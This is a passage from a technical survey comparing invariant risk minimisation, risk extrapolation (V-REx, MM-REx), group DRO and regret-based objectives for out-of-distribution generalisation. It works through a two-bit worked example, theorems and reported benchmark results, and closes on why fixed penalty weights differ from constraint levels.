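Kamath and colleagues give an example in which the exact constraint selects the wrong predictor. X1 and X2 each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and in every environment the average label is 0.3·X1 given X1 and 0.3·X2 given X2. Predicting 0.3·X1 and predicting 0.3·X2 are therefore both invariant, though using both features together is not. The environments differ in how often X2 is zero, when it gives no information about the label. With θ as the parameter that controls this, the risks are

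R_e(0.3·X1) = 0.47 and R_e(0.3·X2) = 0.47 + 0.09·θ_e

If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects X2. But θ can be as high as ⅓ in other environments, and the risk of using X2 then approaches 0.5, the same risk as always predicting zero.

This example doesn't contradict the theorem, because its environments keep the average label given X2 fixed. Toyota and Fukumizu's E_all includes environments that change it, so a representation that uses X2 would violate their invariance condition. The guarantee is strongest when the spurious features can change in every possible way. If some changes are impossible, more than one invariant predictor may remain, and average training risk is not a reliable way to choose between them.

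### How many environments the linear case needs

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues give conditions under which invariance across the training environments extends to all environments. They assume that the label is a linear function of hidden invariant features plus zero-mean noise that is independent of those features. The model's input is a linear mixture of the invariant features and other features, which may be correlated with the noise in any way. A linear map must be able to recover the invariant features from this mixture.

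Let d be the number of observed dimensions and r the rank of Φ, meaning the number of independent features it keeps. If a representation of rank r is invariant across more than

d − r + d/r

training environments, and these differ from each other in enough directions, then it is invariant across all environments. Sets of environments that fail the second requirement are exceptional, in the sense that a random choice would almost never produce one. The theorem does not cover the two-bit example, because sign flips are not independent additive noise.

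A representation of higher rank needs fewer environments. With d = 20, the number of environments must exceed 12 for r = 10 and 39 for r = 1. Arjovsky and colleagues used only three environments in their regression experiments, which had ten invariant and ten spurious features. IRMv1 still estimated the weights most accurately in all eight variants, usually with errors orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. In half of the variants, a hidden variable influenced both the features and the label, which the theorem doesn't allow. The theorem's number of environments is therefore sufficient but not always necessary.

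Rosenfeld and colleagues object that the IRM objective does not control r, so the theorem does not show that the solution IRM selects is invariant. They also point out that d can be very large. For 784-pixel images generated from ten invariant and ten spurious features, a representation of rank 10 would need more than 850 environments.

By their own count, eleven environments would be enough, since the result requires only more environments than spurious dimensions. It assumes that the features are normally distributed given the label, that only the spurious ones have means and variances that change between environments, and that the input is a linear function of the features.

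Two environments are too few for the IRM constraint to exclude two spurious features. Suppose both features have variance 1, and for the label +1 their means are (2, 1) in one environment and (1, 2) in the other, with the signs reversed for the label −1. The best weights on the two features differ between environments, but their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both, so the best coefficient on the sum is the same. A representation that keeps the invariant features and this sum therefore satisfies the IRM constraint, and it has lower risk than the invariant features alone because it contains more information about the label. In a third environment with means (2, 2), the sum would have mean 4, and no other combination of the two features has the same relation to the label in all three environments.

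Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when the shared spurious combination is informative enough, a predictor that uses only spurious features satisfies the constraint and makes fewer training errors than the invariant predictor. In the example, with equally common labels and a single invariant feature, this happens if that feature's mean is less than about 2.1 standard deviations from zero. If the signs of the spurious means reversed at test time, the predictor would be wrong almost every time it had been right in training.

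### Nearly satisfying the constraint with a non-linear model

Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a non-linear predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and all features elsewhere. This predictor comes extremely close to satisfying the IRM constraint. They define "near" by drawing a ball around the mean of the spurious features for each label in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all the data.

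Suppose the spurious features have variance 1. The share of training data outside the balls is then at most

exp(−d_s · min(k − 1, (k − 1)²) / 8)

where d_s is the number of spurious dimensions and k is a number above 1 that sets the size of the balls. With d_s = 1,000 and k = 1.5, that is less than one example in ten trillion. The squared gradient in the IRM penalty shrinks with the square of this share, so no realistic dataset could separate this predictor from the truly invariant one.

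In high dimensions, the test data can fall outside the balls without an extreme shift, because the means of randomly chosen environments are normally about that far apart. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM offers no real improvement over ERM here. They argue that ERM or group DRO would do about as well as IRM if the training environments covered the whole space of possible environments.

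That conclusion depends on test inputs falling in regions with almost no training inputs, and Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap. In the two-bit example, all four combinations of X1 and X2 occur in every environment, so there is no separate region where a predictor could behave differently at test time. The exact constraint selects X1 alone in this example, while ERM and group DRO do badly at β = 0.9. It is less clear how far the negative result applies to images, because a new hospital or camera may produce inputs that differ from all the training data in some respects and overlap with them in others.

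### Finite samples and a tolerance

Because sampling error can leave the exact constraint with no useful solution, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, analyse a version with a tolerance:

minimise over Φ: average risk, subject to: average over e of [d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1]² ≤ ε

The environments can carry different weights in both averages. When working with samples, Ahuja and colleagues estimate both quantities from data.

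The tolerance ε has to be small. In the original two-bit example, the left side of the constraint is 0.0018 for the ERM predictor, so any larger ε leaves ERM as the solution. The paper's most general guarantee is that exactly the same predictors satisfy the estimated constraint and the true one, but the number of examples this requires grows at least as fast as 1/ε². For squared loss with predictions between −1 and 1, the formula gives more than 250 million examples at ε = 0.001. This is a worst-case bound, and the experiments needed far fewer.

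Whether IRM improves on ERM depends on how the environments differ. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes between environments but the average label for each input doesn't. ERM and IRM then converge to the same predictor, which has the lowest OOD risk. For large model classes, they need about the same amount of data to reach it, so neither has a clear advantage.

The result changes if a feature is spuriously correlated with the label. This can happen through a *confounder*, a hidden variable that influences both, or because the feature is *anti-causal*, meaning that the label influences the feature. X2 in the two-bit example is anti-causal. In linear models of this kind, Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM remains biased even with unlimited data. IRM with tolerance ε/2 comes within √ε of the ideal weights, with high probability, once the number of examples exceeds

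(16·L⁴/ε²) · log(2H/δ)

Here L bounds the derivative for a single example, H is the number of candidate models and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Halving the distance to the ideal weights requires cutting ε to a quarter, which takes sixteen times as many examples. Ahuja and colleagues have corrected an error in an earlier version of the proof without changing the main findings.

The guarantee requires every candidate model to have weights above some minimum size, which excludes the zero predictor and anything close to it. It also requires environments diverse enough to satisfy a stronger form of the condition in the original linear theorem. If the label is a polynomial of degree k in the invariant features, the number of environments has to grow with the k-th power of the input dimension. In practice, the number of hospitals or cameras is therefore likely to be the limit well before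 the number of images from each.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the distinction on four versions of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. In one version, biased selection of images created the correlation between colour and label, so the distribution of labels given the image was the same in every environment. IRM and ERM performed similarly on it. In the other three, which used an anti-causal colour, a confounder or both, IRM made fewer test errors. With a confounder, however, IRM's error rate was still 45%, only slightly better than guessing, compared with 70% for ERM.

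### Extrapolating the penalty

IRMv1 has another weakness in large networks. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that a low training risk is enough to make the penalty small, whatever features the model uses. If the training risks sum to at most s, then in every training environment

[d/dw R_e(w·Φ)]² ≤ 2·L_Φ·s

where L_Φ limits how fast the derivative can change with w. The argument is short. If the derivative were larger than this, a single step in w would reduce the risk below zero, which is impossible for a loss that is never negative. A network that has memorised its training data, colours and label noise included, therefore has almost no penalty left to reduce.

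Their repair replaces the squared average derivative in each environment with J_e, the average of the squared derivatives of the individual examples. J_e is never smaller than the original penalty and, unlike the original, is linear in the data distribution. A weighted sum of the J_e therefore equals the value for a mixture of environments, and negative weights extend this to hypothetical environments outside the range of the training ones.

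One version of the repair, mm-IRMv1, penalises the largest weighted sum of the J_e over all weights that add up to 1 and are no lower than a chosen negative number. With two environments and a minimum weight of −1, the penalty is twice the larger J_e minus the smaller one. The other version, v-IRMv1, penalises the sum of the J_e plus a multiple of their variance.

In the two-bit example with α = 0.25, the extrapolation is essential. For ERM, J_e is 0.099 at β = 0.1 and 0.180 at β = 0.2. For X1 alone it is 0.1875 in both environments, because individual examples still have nonzero derivatives even though these average to zero. Adding up the J_e would therefore favour ERM. With a minimum weight of −1, the mm-IRMv1 penalty is 0.261 for ERM and 0.1875 for X1 alone, so it favours the invariant predictor. However, the penalty is no longer zero for the invariant predictor, only for the zero predictor,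 so a very large λ would push the model towards predicting zero.

Yoshida and Slavakis first tested the repair on a linear regression with five invariant and five spurious features. Each environment has a number that sets its noise level, so similar numbers mean similar environments. The true weights are 1 on every invariant feature and 0 on every spurious one. The table gives the mean squared error of the learned weights, for invariant features and then for spurious features:

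| Training environments | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.487 / 0.205 | 0.414 / 0.218 | 0.218 / 0.131 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.798 / 0.464 | 0.503 / 0.360 | 0.222 / 0.206 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.418 / 0.686 | 1.151 / 0.581 | 1.006 / 0.564 |

The clearest gain is in the middle row, where mm-IRMv1 reduces the error on the invariant weights by 72%. In the top row the differences are well within the variation between the three runs. Extrapolation can only magnify existing differences between environments, and in the bottom row the environments are so similar that every method does worse on the invariant weights than setting them to zero, which would give an error of exactly 1.

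The gains on images were smaller. With ResNet-18, which has about 11.7 million parameters, accuracy on the reversed colours of Colored MNIST was 30.9% for ERM, 64.7% for IRMv1, 66.8% for mm-IRMv1 and 68.1% for v-IRMv1. Near the end of training, IRMv1's penalty was close to zero but its test accuracy remained below that of both new versions, as expected from the theorem. In a much smaller network, mm-IRMv1 did best, with 67.0% against 65.7% for IRMv1. Yoshida and Slavakis suggest that taking a maximum makes large networks harder to train because the environment with the largest penalty can change abruptly.

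These Colored MNIST figures are probably optimistic, since the team selected models using validation data from the test environment. For PACS, they selected models using only the training environments, and the advantage over ERM disappeared. ERM reached 76.7% on unseen paintings, compared with 75.5% for IRMv1, 75.9% for v-IRMv1 and 72.7% for mm-IRMv1.

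## The V-REx constraint: nearly equal loss in every environment

V-REx uses only the risk from each training environment and requires these risks to be nearly equal. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, along with a minimax version called MM-REx. They assume that future environments will differ in the same ways as the training environments, but possibly by more.

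### From group DRO to MM-REx

Group DRO covers only weighted averages of the training risks, in which no weight is below zero. MM-REx allows negative weights, down to a chosen minimum c_min:

minimise over f: max Σ c_e·R_e(f), over all weights with Σ c_e = 1 and every c_e ≥ c_min

Moving weight from an environment with a lower risk to the one with the highest risk always increases the sum. At the maximum, every environment except the worst therefore has weight c_min, and the worst has whatever brings the total to 1. With m training environments, this gives

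R_MM(f) = (1 − m·c_min)·max R_e(f) + c_min·Σ R_e(f)

Setting c_min = 0 gives group DRO. With three environments and c_min = −1, the environment with the highest risk has weight 3 and the other two each have weight −1, so raising the risk in those two lowers the objective.

Negative weights extrapolate because risk is linear in the data distribution, so a weighted sum of risks equals the risk on the same weighted sum of distributions. In the two-bit example, weights of 2 on β = 0.2 and −1 on β = 0.1 give exactly the risk at 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3, although no training data have that β. Weights of 8 and −7 give the risk at β = 0.9, the test environment. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) describes such sums as amplifying the changes that produced the training environments.

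Extrapolation can produce invalid probabilities. Weights of 9 and −8 give β = 1, and more extreme weights give a probability above 1. Krueger and colleagues show the same problem with two binary inputs and four training environments, in which the first input equals 1 with probability 0.4 or 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1 or 0.9. With c_min = −0.5, one of the extreme combinations gives the second input a probability of −0.7 of equalling 1. No data could follow such a distribution, but training can still minimise the weighted sum of risks.

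For the two-bit example with c_min = −1, MM-REx gives a ≈ 0.438 and b ≈ 0.313. Since a is now larger than b, the predicted label follows X1 and is right 75% of the time in every environment. But the predictor's risk at β = 0.9 is still 0.621, compared with 0.375 for X1 alone. At c_min = −3, the extrapolation reaches β = 0.5, where X2 contains no information about the label, and MM-REx uses X1 alone. Lowering c_min further doesn't change the solution.

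Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, question whether this is a good model of extrapolation. The worst case is always one of m fixed combinations, so MM-REx has the same form as group DRO. But a convex risk multiplied by a negative weight is no longer convex, and they prove that doing well over all the allowed combinations is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

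They also study a repeated game in which test environments arrive one at a time and the model retrains after each. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a lower total excess loss in this game than ERM or a noisy variant of it. The two-bit result is consistent with this because it concerns a single test environment, on which the model is tested before it can learn from it.

### The V-REx gradient

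V-REx replaces the maximum with a penalty on the variance of the training risks:

minimise over f: R̄(f) + λ·Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f))

The original formula has the sum of the risks instead of their average R̄, which only changes the scale of λ. As a constrained problem, V-REx minimises R̄ subject to a bound on the variance of the risks or, equivalently, on their standard deviation.

To find the gradient, write the variance as the average of (R_e − R̄)². Changing one environment's risk also changes R̄, but the deviations from R̄ add up to zero, so that indirect effect cancels. What remains is

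gradient = (1/m)·Σ [1 + 2λ(R_e − R̄)]·∇R_e

An environment with average risk has a weight of 1, as in ERM, and harder environments have larger weights. If an environment's risk is more than 1/(2λ) below the average, its weight is negative and a training step pushes its loss up. Qiao and Low (2024) give this derivation in *Understanding Domain Generalization* and call the effect "unlearning". They note that the best-performing models tend to have λ above 100, where a risk 0.005 below the average makes the weight negative.

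For the ERM predictor in the two-bit example, the training risks are 0.051 above and below their average, so the weight on β = 0.1 is negative for any λ above about 9.8. At λ = 100 the two weights are about −9.2 and 11.2, which gives the same step as ordinary training on data with β ≈ 0.66. As the risks converge, both weights return to 1 and V-REx extrapolates less, whereas in MM-REx c_min fixes the amount of extrapolation.

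In the two-bit example, any method that moves from the ERM predictor to one that uses only X1 must raise the loss in an environment where the model already does well. At β = 0.1, the risk rises from 0.167 to 0.375.

The MM-REx gradient jumps whenever a different environment becomes the one with the highest loss, while the V-REx gradient changes smoothly. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is why V-REx was more stable in their experiments.

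### How far a bound on the spread extends

In the two-bit example, q_e appears in the risk only in the term −b·q_e(1 − ap), so

standard deviation of R_e = |b(1 − ap)| × standard deviation of q_e

The training values of q_e are 0.8 and 0.6, with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.1. The test value, −0.8, is 15 standard deviations below the mean. The risk at β = 0.9 therefore differs from the average training risk by exactly 15 times the standard deviation of the training risks. For ERM, the difference is 15 × 0.051, which accounts for the increase from 0.218 to 0.985.

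Keeping the standard deviation of the risks at or below s therefore limits the extra risk at β = 0.9 to 15s. With s = 0.01, the solution is a ≈ 0.488 and b ≈ 0.132. Its average training risk is 0.314 and its risk at β = 0.9 is 0.464. The difference is 0.15, the largest the constraint allows.

The factor of 15 depends on how different the training environments are. If they had β = 0.14 and 0.16, the mean of q_e would still be 0.7, but its standard deviation would be 0.02 and the factor would be 75. Guaranteeing the same limit on extra risk would then require a bound five times tighter, which is harder to check because each estimated risk has sampling error.

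If s is zero, b(1 − ap) must be zero, so either b = 0 or a = 1/p = 2. With b = 0, using X1 alone gives the lowest average risk. With a = 2, the terms containing q_e cancel for any value of b, and the risk is ½(3 + b²) in every environment. That is at least 1.5, while always predicting zero has a risk of 0.5, so this solution does not minimise the average risk. The same is true for any p between 0 and 1, because the lowest risk with a = 1/p is 1/p² times the risk of using X1 alone.

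Equal risks are therefore not enough; they must also be low. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) trained a network on Colored MNIST to have equal risks at a series of chosen levels instead of the lowest possible level. Its best accuracy barely changed when they made the labels independent of the digits' shape, so it was apparently using only colour. At one point in training it predicted one label for red digits and the other for green, and later the reverse.

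Xie and colleagues' own method penalises the standard deviation of the risks instead of the variance. Their analysis also extends the factor of 15 to other problems. If the distribution in a new environment is a weighted sum of the training distributions, with weights c_e that add up to 1 and may be negative, then

R_new − R̄ ≤ (standard deviation of the training risks) × √(m·Σ(c_e − 1/m)²)

Weights of 8 and −7 give 15, as before. If the new environment changes something that did not vary in training, its distribution is not a weighted sum of this kind, and the bound does not apply to its risk.

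With two training environments, penalising the standard deviation with weight k is the same as MM-REx with k = 1 − 2c_min. Xie and colleagues suggest k = 1.96/√m for m environments. If the environments are random draws from a large pool, this makes the objective approximately an upper 97.5% confidence limit on a fixed model's average risk over that pool. For two environments k is about 1.39, which is too small to help much in the two-bit example. The predicted label still follows X2, because a is larger than b only when k exceeds 2. Bounding average risk over the pool is a much weaker aim than protecting against a reversed correlation.

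On PACS, with k = 1.132 for three training environments, the lowest accuracy over the four image styles was 87.4% when paintings were the unseen style. ERM reached 86.6% and group DRO 87.2%, but the differences between the methods are smaller than the variation between runs. Accuracy did not improve consistently on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs.

### When equal risks identify the causes

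Krueger and colleagues prove two theorems about when equal risks lead a model to predict from the causes of the label. A *mechanism* produces each variable from its direct causes and some independent noise. An *intervention* changes a mechanism, for instance by fixing a variable's value. Both theorems assume that the inputs include every direct cause of the label and that the environments differ only through interventions on the inputs. They also assume that the best prediction of the label from its causes has the same expected loss at every input.

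The linear theorem assumes squared loss and variables that are linear functions of one another plus normally distributed noise. The training environments must include three interventions on each input, each fixing it at a different value. Any linear predictor with equal risk in all the training environments then has the true causal coefficients.

To see why, suppose some coefficients are wrong, and take the input furthest downstream among those with wrong coefficients. Fixing this input at a value x leaves the other inputs with wrong coefficients unchanged, so the predictor's risk is a quadratic function of x. A quadratic can take the same value at most twice, so three different values of x cannot all give equal risks. The theorem therefore needs three such environments for each input, or 60 for 20 inputs. A collection of hospitals would not normally provide them, since nobody sets one feature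 of a patient's scan to a fixed value and leaves the rest alone.

The general theorem applies to any mechanisms and to any loss whose expected value is lowest only at the true probabilities, such as cross-entropy. It assumes an environment for every possible intervention on the inputs. Among predictors with equal risk in all these environments, the one with the lowest risk gives the true probability of each label given its causes. The proof uses environments that contain only one input value. A predictor with the wrong probabilities at that value has a higher risk there than the causal predictor, whose risk is the same in every environment. Krueger and colleagues offer this theorem only as insight, because it requires infinitely many environments. Neither theorem covers Colored MNIST, which has two environments.

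Eastwood and colleagues later proved a linear result that does not require particular interventions. Only the label needs to follow a linear equation, and the causal predictor must have equal risk in all environments. The result also assumes, in effect, that no other linear predictor has equal risks as low as the causal predictor's. It covers many more kinds of environment, but this last assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion and would be hard to check without already knowing the causes.

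### Colored MNIST and covariate shift

For their main experiment, Krueger and colleagues took the IRM code for Colored MNIST and replaced only the penalty. They obtained these accuracies:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

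V-REx, IRM and MM-REx differ by no more than the variation between runs. All three perform far better than ERM and group DRO in the test environment, but their settings were tuned on that environment, which would not be possible in a real application.

The same team also ran V-REx on four DomainBed datasets, choosing models by their accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. On Colored MNIST, V-REx scored 52.1%, ERM 52.0% and IRM 51.8%, averaged over each choice of test environment. On the other three datasets, V-REx and ERM scored within one percentage point of each other.

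V-REx and IRM should differ more clearly under covariate shift. IRM has nothing to correct there, but V-REx still penalises a model that does worse on inputs that are common in one environment and rare in another.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that guesses whether an item is cheap or costly. Suppose calling a cheap item costly has a loss of 2 and calling a costly item cheap has a loss of 4. If 10% of items are costly in one training environment and 20% in the other, models trained with ERM or group DRO always guess "cheap", with risks of 0.4 and 0.8. In a new environment where 90% are costly, their risk would be 3.6. The risks are equal only if the model guesses "cheap" one time in three, which gives a risk of 1.33 whatever the share of costly items. That is the lowest possible worst-case risk, but it is well above ERM's risk in either training environment.

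They then made three versions of Colored MNIST that combined covariate shift with the usual change in colour. One varied how common each class was, another varied how common particular digits were, and the third varied which of two shades of each colour appeared. V-REx had higher test accuracy than IRM in every version when both used the original settings. To check whether those settings had put IRM at a disadvantage, they tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance.

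Under severe imbalance, IRM never beat chance, while V-REx beat it in 4.4% of trials for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades. V-REx can therefore cope with more covariate shift than IRM, although most settings failed. At milder imbalances, V-REx more often learned a degenerate rule, such as predicting the opposite of what the colour suggested.

A fairer test used simulated robots. The agents observed a noisy version of the robot's state and a noise-free copy of part of it. The copy helped predict rewards, but its relation to them changed because it was multiplied by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 at test time. Krueger and colleagues tuned the methods on one task and tested them on two others, where V-REx did better than both IRM and ERM. The test shift continues the training shift in the same direction, as risk extrapolation assumes.

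### Timing and memorised labels

How well V-REx works also depends on when the penalty begins. Krueger and colleagues found that a strong penalty at the start of training pushes the network towards a useless constant prediction. If the penalty begins too late, the network has already memorised its training data and, as with IRMv1, there is almost no penalty left to reduce. On Colored MNIST, the penalty worked best when it began after the network had learned useful features but before it had memorised many examples. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which uses V-REx as a baseline for finding directions that represent concepts inside language models, also waits to apply the full penalty. It starts with a penalty weight of 1, then raises the weight later in training and restarts the optimiser when it does.

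Once active, the penalty can limit memorisation. Qiao and Low argue that memorising a wrong label lowers the risk only in the environment that contains it. If that environment's risk falls far enough below the average, its weight becomes negative and training undoes the memorisation. They trained networks on Colored MNIST with 25% label noise for 20,000 steps. The networks trained with ERM and group DRO memorised the noisy labels, while those trained with V-REx and IRM mostly did not.

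This could matter for generalisation, because label noise makes ERM more likely to rely on spurious features. Gradient descent tends to find the solution with the smallest weights. Qiao and Low prove, for a simplified linear model with more parameters than examples, that as noise increases, a classifier using the spurious features becomes more likely to have smaller weights than one using the invariant features. More training data makes this less likely.

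The advantage did not carry over reliably to real images. On Waterbirds with 10% label noise, worst-group accuracy was 59.2% for V-REx and 61.4% for ERM when the dataset's four groups served as environments. With two environments whose correlations differed slightly, V-REx reached 66.6% and ERM 64.6%. V-REx rarely matched ERM on the other image datasets tested. One likely reason is that the spurious correlation differed by less than two percentage points between the two Waterbirds environments, compared with ten in Colored MNIST. Pretrained networks also need fewer training steps, which leaves less time for memorisation.

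### When environments differ in noise

Equal loss is the wrong demand if some environments have noisier labels than others. Krueger and colleagues show this with a linear example in which X1 causes the label and the label causes X2:

Y = X1 + N_Y and X2 = Y + N_2

Let X1 and N_2 have variance 1, and let the label noise N_Y have variance 1 in one training environment and 2 in the other. The best prediction from the cause is X1 itself, whose mean squared error is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. The V-REx constraint excludes this predictor because its risks differ. Among linear predictors with equal risks, X2 has the lowest average risk. Its error comes only from N_2, so its risk is 1 in both environments. If the variance of N_2 rose to 10 at test time, the risk of predicting from X2 would also rise to 10, while the risk of predicting from X1 would still depend only on the label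 noise.

IRM correctly selects X1 here, because the best coefficient on X1 alone is 1 in both environments, whereas the best coefficient on X2 alone is 2/3 in one and 3/4 in the other. If the training environments differed in the variance of N_2 instead of the label noise, V-REx would also select X1, because only predictors that ignore X2 would have equal risk in both.

Experiments on the regression tasks from the IRM paper showed the same pattern. Both methods estimated the weights with a mean squared error below 0.01 when the noise in the label's effects varied. When the label noise varied, the error on the non-causal weights in one task was 0.10 for IRM and 19.2 for risk extrapolation. Krueger and colleagues tried subtracting each environment's label variance before comparing risks. This reduced risk extrapolation's error in that task from 19.2 to 1.0, but in the tasks with equal label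 noise it raised the error on the causal weights from below 0.01 to more than 0.8.

IRM's advantage holds only when the noise leaves the average label unchanged. If two hospitals record binary diagnoses with different error rates, the average label for a given scan differs between them, so the exact IRM constraint also rules out the invariant feature.

Environments can have unequal risks even when their labels are equally reliable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, prove that a predictor using only the causal features has equal loss across environments if those features have the same distribution in each. A hospital that sees more patients with early, barely visible pneumonia would violate that condition. Its scans would be harder to classify, so even the correct predictor would have a higher risk there. The causal theorems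 avoid this problem by assuming that every input is equally hard.

Unequal difficulty can affect V-REx from the start of training. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) analyses the penalty for a model that has learned almost nothing. If such a model has equal risks in all environments, as the zero predictor does in the two-bit example, the penalty has little effect on whether the model begins to use a feature. If the risks differ, the penalty has a stronger effect and can encourage the model to learn a spurious feature that is most useful in the highest-risk environment.

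An obvious correction is to compare regrets instead of risks. A predictor's *regret* in an environment is its risk minus that of the best predictor in the whole model class, whatever features that predictor uses, so noise that no model could predict cancels out. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example with one noiseless environment and one noisy one. Minimising the highest risk leads to a worst regret of 0.21, while minimising the highest regret reduces it to 0.03. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) found that as the noise in some groups increased, group DRO's solution moved towards those groups, while the regret-based solution did not move. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* explains that if the model class contains the best predictor for each environment,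 minimising the highest regret is equivalent to minimising the highest squared error with the noise removed.

Requiring equal regrets instead of equal risks would not fix V-REx, however. In the original two-bit example, the lowest possible risks are 0.161 at β = 0.1 and 0.264 at β = 0.2, and the predictors that reach them use X2. The predictor that uses only X1 therefore has regrets of 0.214 and 0.111, while the ERM predictor's regrets are both between 0.005 and 0.007, so requiring equal regrets would favour ERM. The right amount to subtract from each risk is the noise that remains after predicting from the invariant features alone, but calculating it requires knowing which features are invariant.

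## Why a penalty weight is not a constraint level

In practice, people mostly use the IRM and V-REx terms as penalties with a fixed weight λ, instead of bounding them by a level ε. The two approaches can give the same solution, but the λ needed for this depends on more than ε, and in some problems no such λ exists.

### The Lagrangian and gradient descent-ascent

The usual way to train a model under a constraint is to combine the average risk and the constraint in one function, the *Lagrangian*. With g for the OOD term, it is

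L(θ, μ) = R̄(θ) + μ·(g(θ) − ε), with μ ≥ 0

μ is the multiplier. Solving the constrained problem means choosing θ to minimise the maximum of L over μ ≥ 0. If g(θ) is above ε, L grows without limit as μ increases, so θ cannot be the solution. If g(θ) is at or below ε, the maximum is R̄(θ).

*Gradient descent-ascent* alternates between the two variables:

μ ← max(0, μ + η_μ·(g(θ) − ε))

θ ← θ − η_θ·(∇R̄(θ) + μ·∇g(θ))

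Here η_μ and η_θ are step sizes, and μ normally starts at zero. For V-REx, g is the variance of the training risks. For IRMv1, it is the average squared derivative with respect to the dummy scale. While g exceeds ε, μ rises and the next steps give more weight to reducing g. Once g is below ε, μ falls and training goes back to reducing the average risk. Setting η_μ to zero gives an ordinary fixed penalty.

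In the two-bit example with α = 0.25 and training environments at β = 0.1 and 0.2, we limit the variance of the risks to 0.0001. The ERM predictor's risks have a variance of 0.0026, which is above the limit, so μ rises. If we hold a at 0.5, μ settles at about 261, where b is 0.133 and the variance is exactly 0.0001.

### When a fixed weight works and when it cannot

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are the wrong default for requirements that a model must meet. They start with the case in which a fixed weight is justified. If the objective and the constraint are both convex, and the constrained solution has a multiplier μ*, using μ* as a fixed weight gives the same solution, because the gradient of R̄ + μ*·g is zero at that solution and a convex function has its minimum wherever its gradient is zero.

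In the two-bit example, a bound on one environment's risk is a convex constraint. If the risk at β = 0.2 must be at most 0.265, which is between the lowest possible value of 0.264 and ERM's 0.269, the multiplier is about 1. If we knew this in advance, we could add the risk at β = 0.2 to the average risk with that weight and train normally. But finding the multiplier generally requires solving the constrained problem.

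The IRM and V-REx terms are not convex even for this small model. A convex function that is zero at two points cannot be positive halfway between them. The IRMv1 penalty is zero for both the zero predictor and the one that uses X1 alone, but positive for the predictor halfway between them, with a = 0.25 and b = 0.

Ramirez and colleagues show what can go wrong without convexity, in an example they adapted from a pair of blog posts:

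minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2

Since cos x falls as x grows, the solution is the largest x allowed, arcsin ε. The penalised version minimises cos x + c·sin x for a fixed weight c. This function is concave, so its minimum is always at an end of the interval. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the constraint fails. If c is above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is 0 and the constraint holds, but cos x is at its largest. At c = 1, both ends are minima. With ε = 0.5, the solution is π/6 and its multiplier is 0.577, but a fixed weight of 0.577 gives π/2.

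More generally, the best objective value at each constraint level forms a curve. Minimising with a fixed penalty weight can reach only the points where this curve touches its convex envelope, the highest convex curve that never rises above it. Checking whether the point at the chosen level is one of them requires already knowing the curve around that level.

Plain descent-ascent also fails on the cosine example. It circles the solution or gets stuck at an end of the interval, because L is concave in x for every multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the multiplier with a PI controller, which sets the multiplier from both the current and the accumulated violation. With enough damping, the method found arcsin ε at every constraint level they tested.

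A fixed weight can also solve the problem if it multiplies the *violation*, max(0, g − ε), instead of g itself. With ε = 0.5, the function cos x + 2·max(0, sin x − 0.5) has its minimum at π/6, as required. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such classical penalty methods from their criticism. They object to weighted sums in which ε does not appear, and the standard IRMv1 and V-REx objectives have this form.

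In the two-bit example, unlike the cosine example, the lowest average risk is a convex function of the V-REx level, so every level above zero has a matching weight. Nobody knows whether this holds for a neural network.

### How much tuning each approach needs

Even when a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it can take several training runs. Ramirez and colleagues aimed to train a small digit classifier with at most half of its weights active. They began with penalty weights of 0.001 and 1, which left 84.5% and 25.3% of the network active, and then repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. They needed seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of the target, at a penalty weight of 0.221. All seven networks reached at least 99.96% accuracy on the training data, so the experiment measures how much training the search requires but provides little evidence about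 accuracy.

In a second comparison, a linear classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues took 20 values from 0 to 100 and used each first as a penalty weight and then as the step size η_μ in descent-ascent. No penalty weight gave 70%. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next weight, 2.15, gave 75% with 74% accuracy. Descent-ascent reached 70% for 15 of the 20 step sizes, with 84% accuracy and a final multiplier between 1.83 and 1.86. They acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a weight that works, but argue that a poor weight changes the problem being solved, while a poor step size only affects how well the intended problem is solved.

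The extra computation was only about 5% in this task and under 2% in the digit task. But neither experiment involved an OOD term, and both targets were quantities with an obvious meaning.

### Why squared terms never quite reach zero

Squaring causes a further difficulty for both the IRMv1 and V-REx terms. The slope of x² is zero at x = 0, so the gradient of a squared term shrinks as the term approaches zero, while the gradient of the average risk still acts in the opposite direction.

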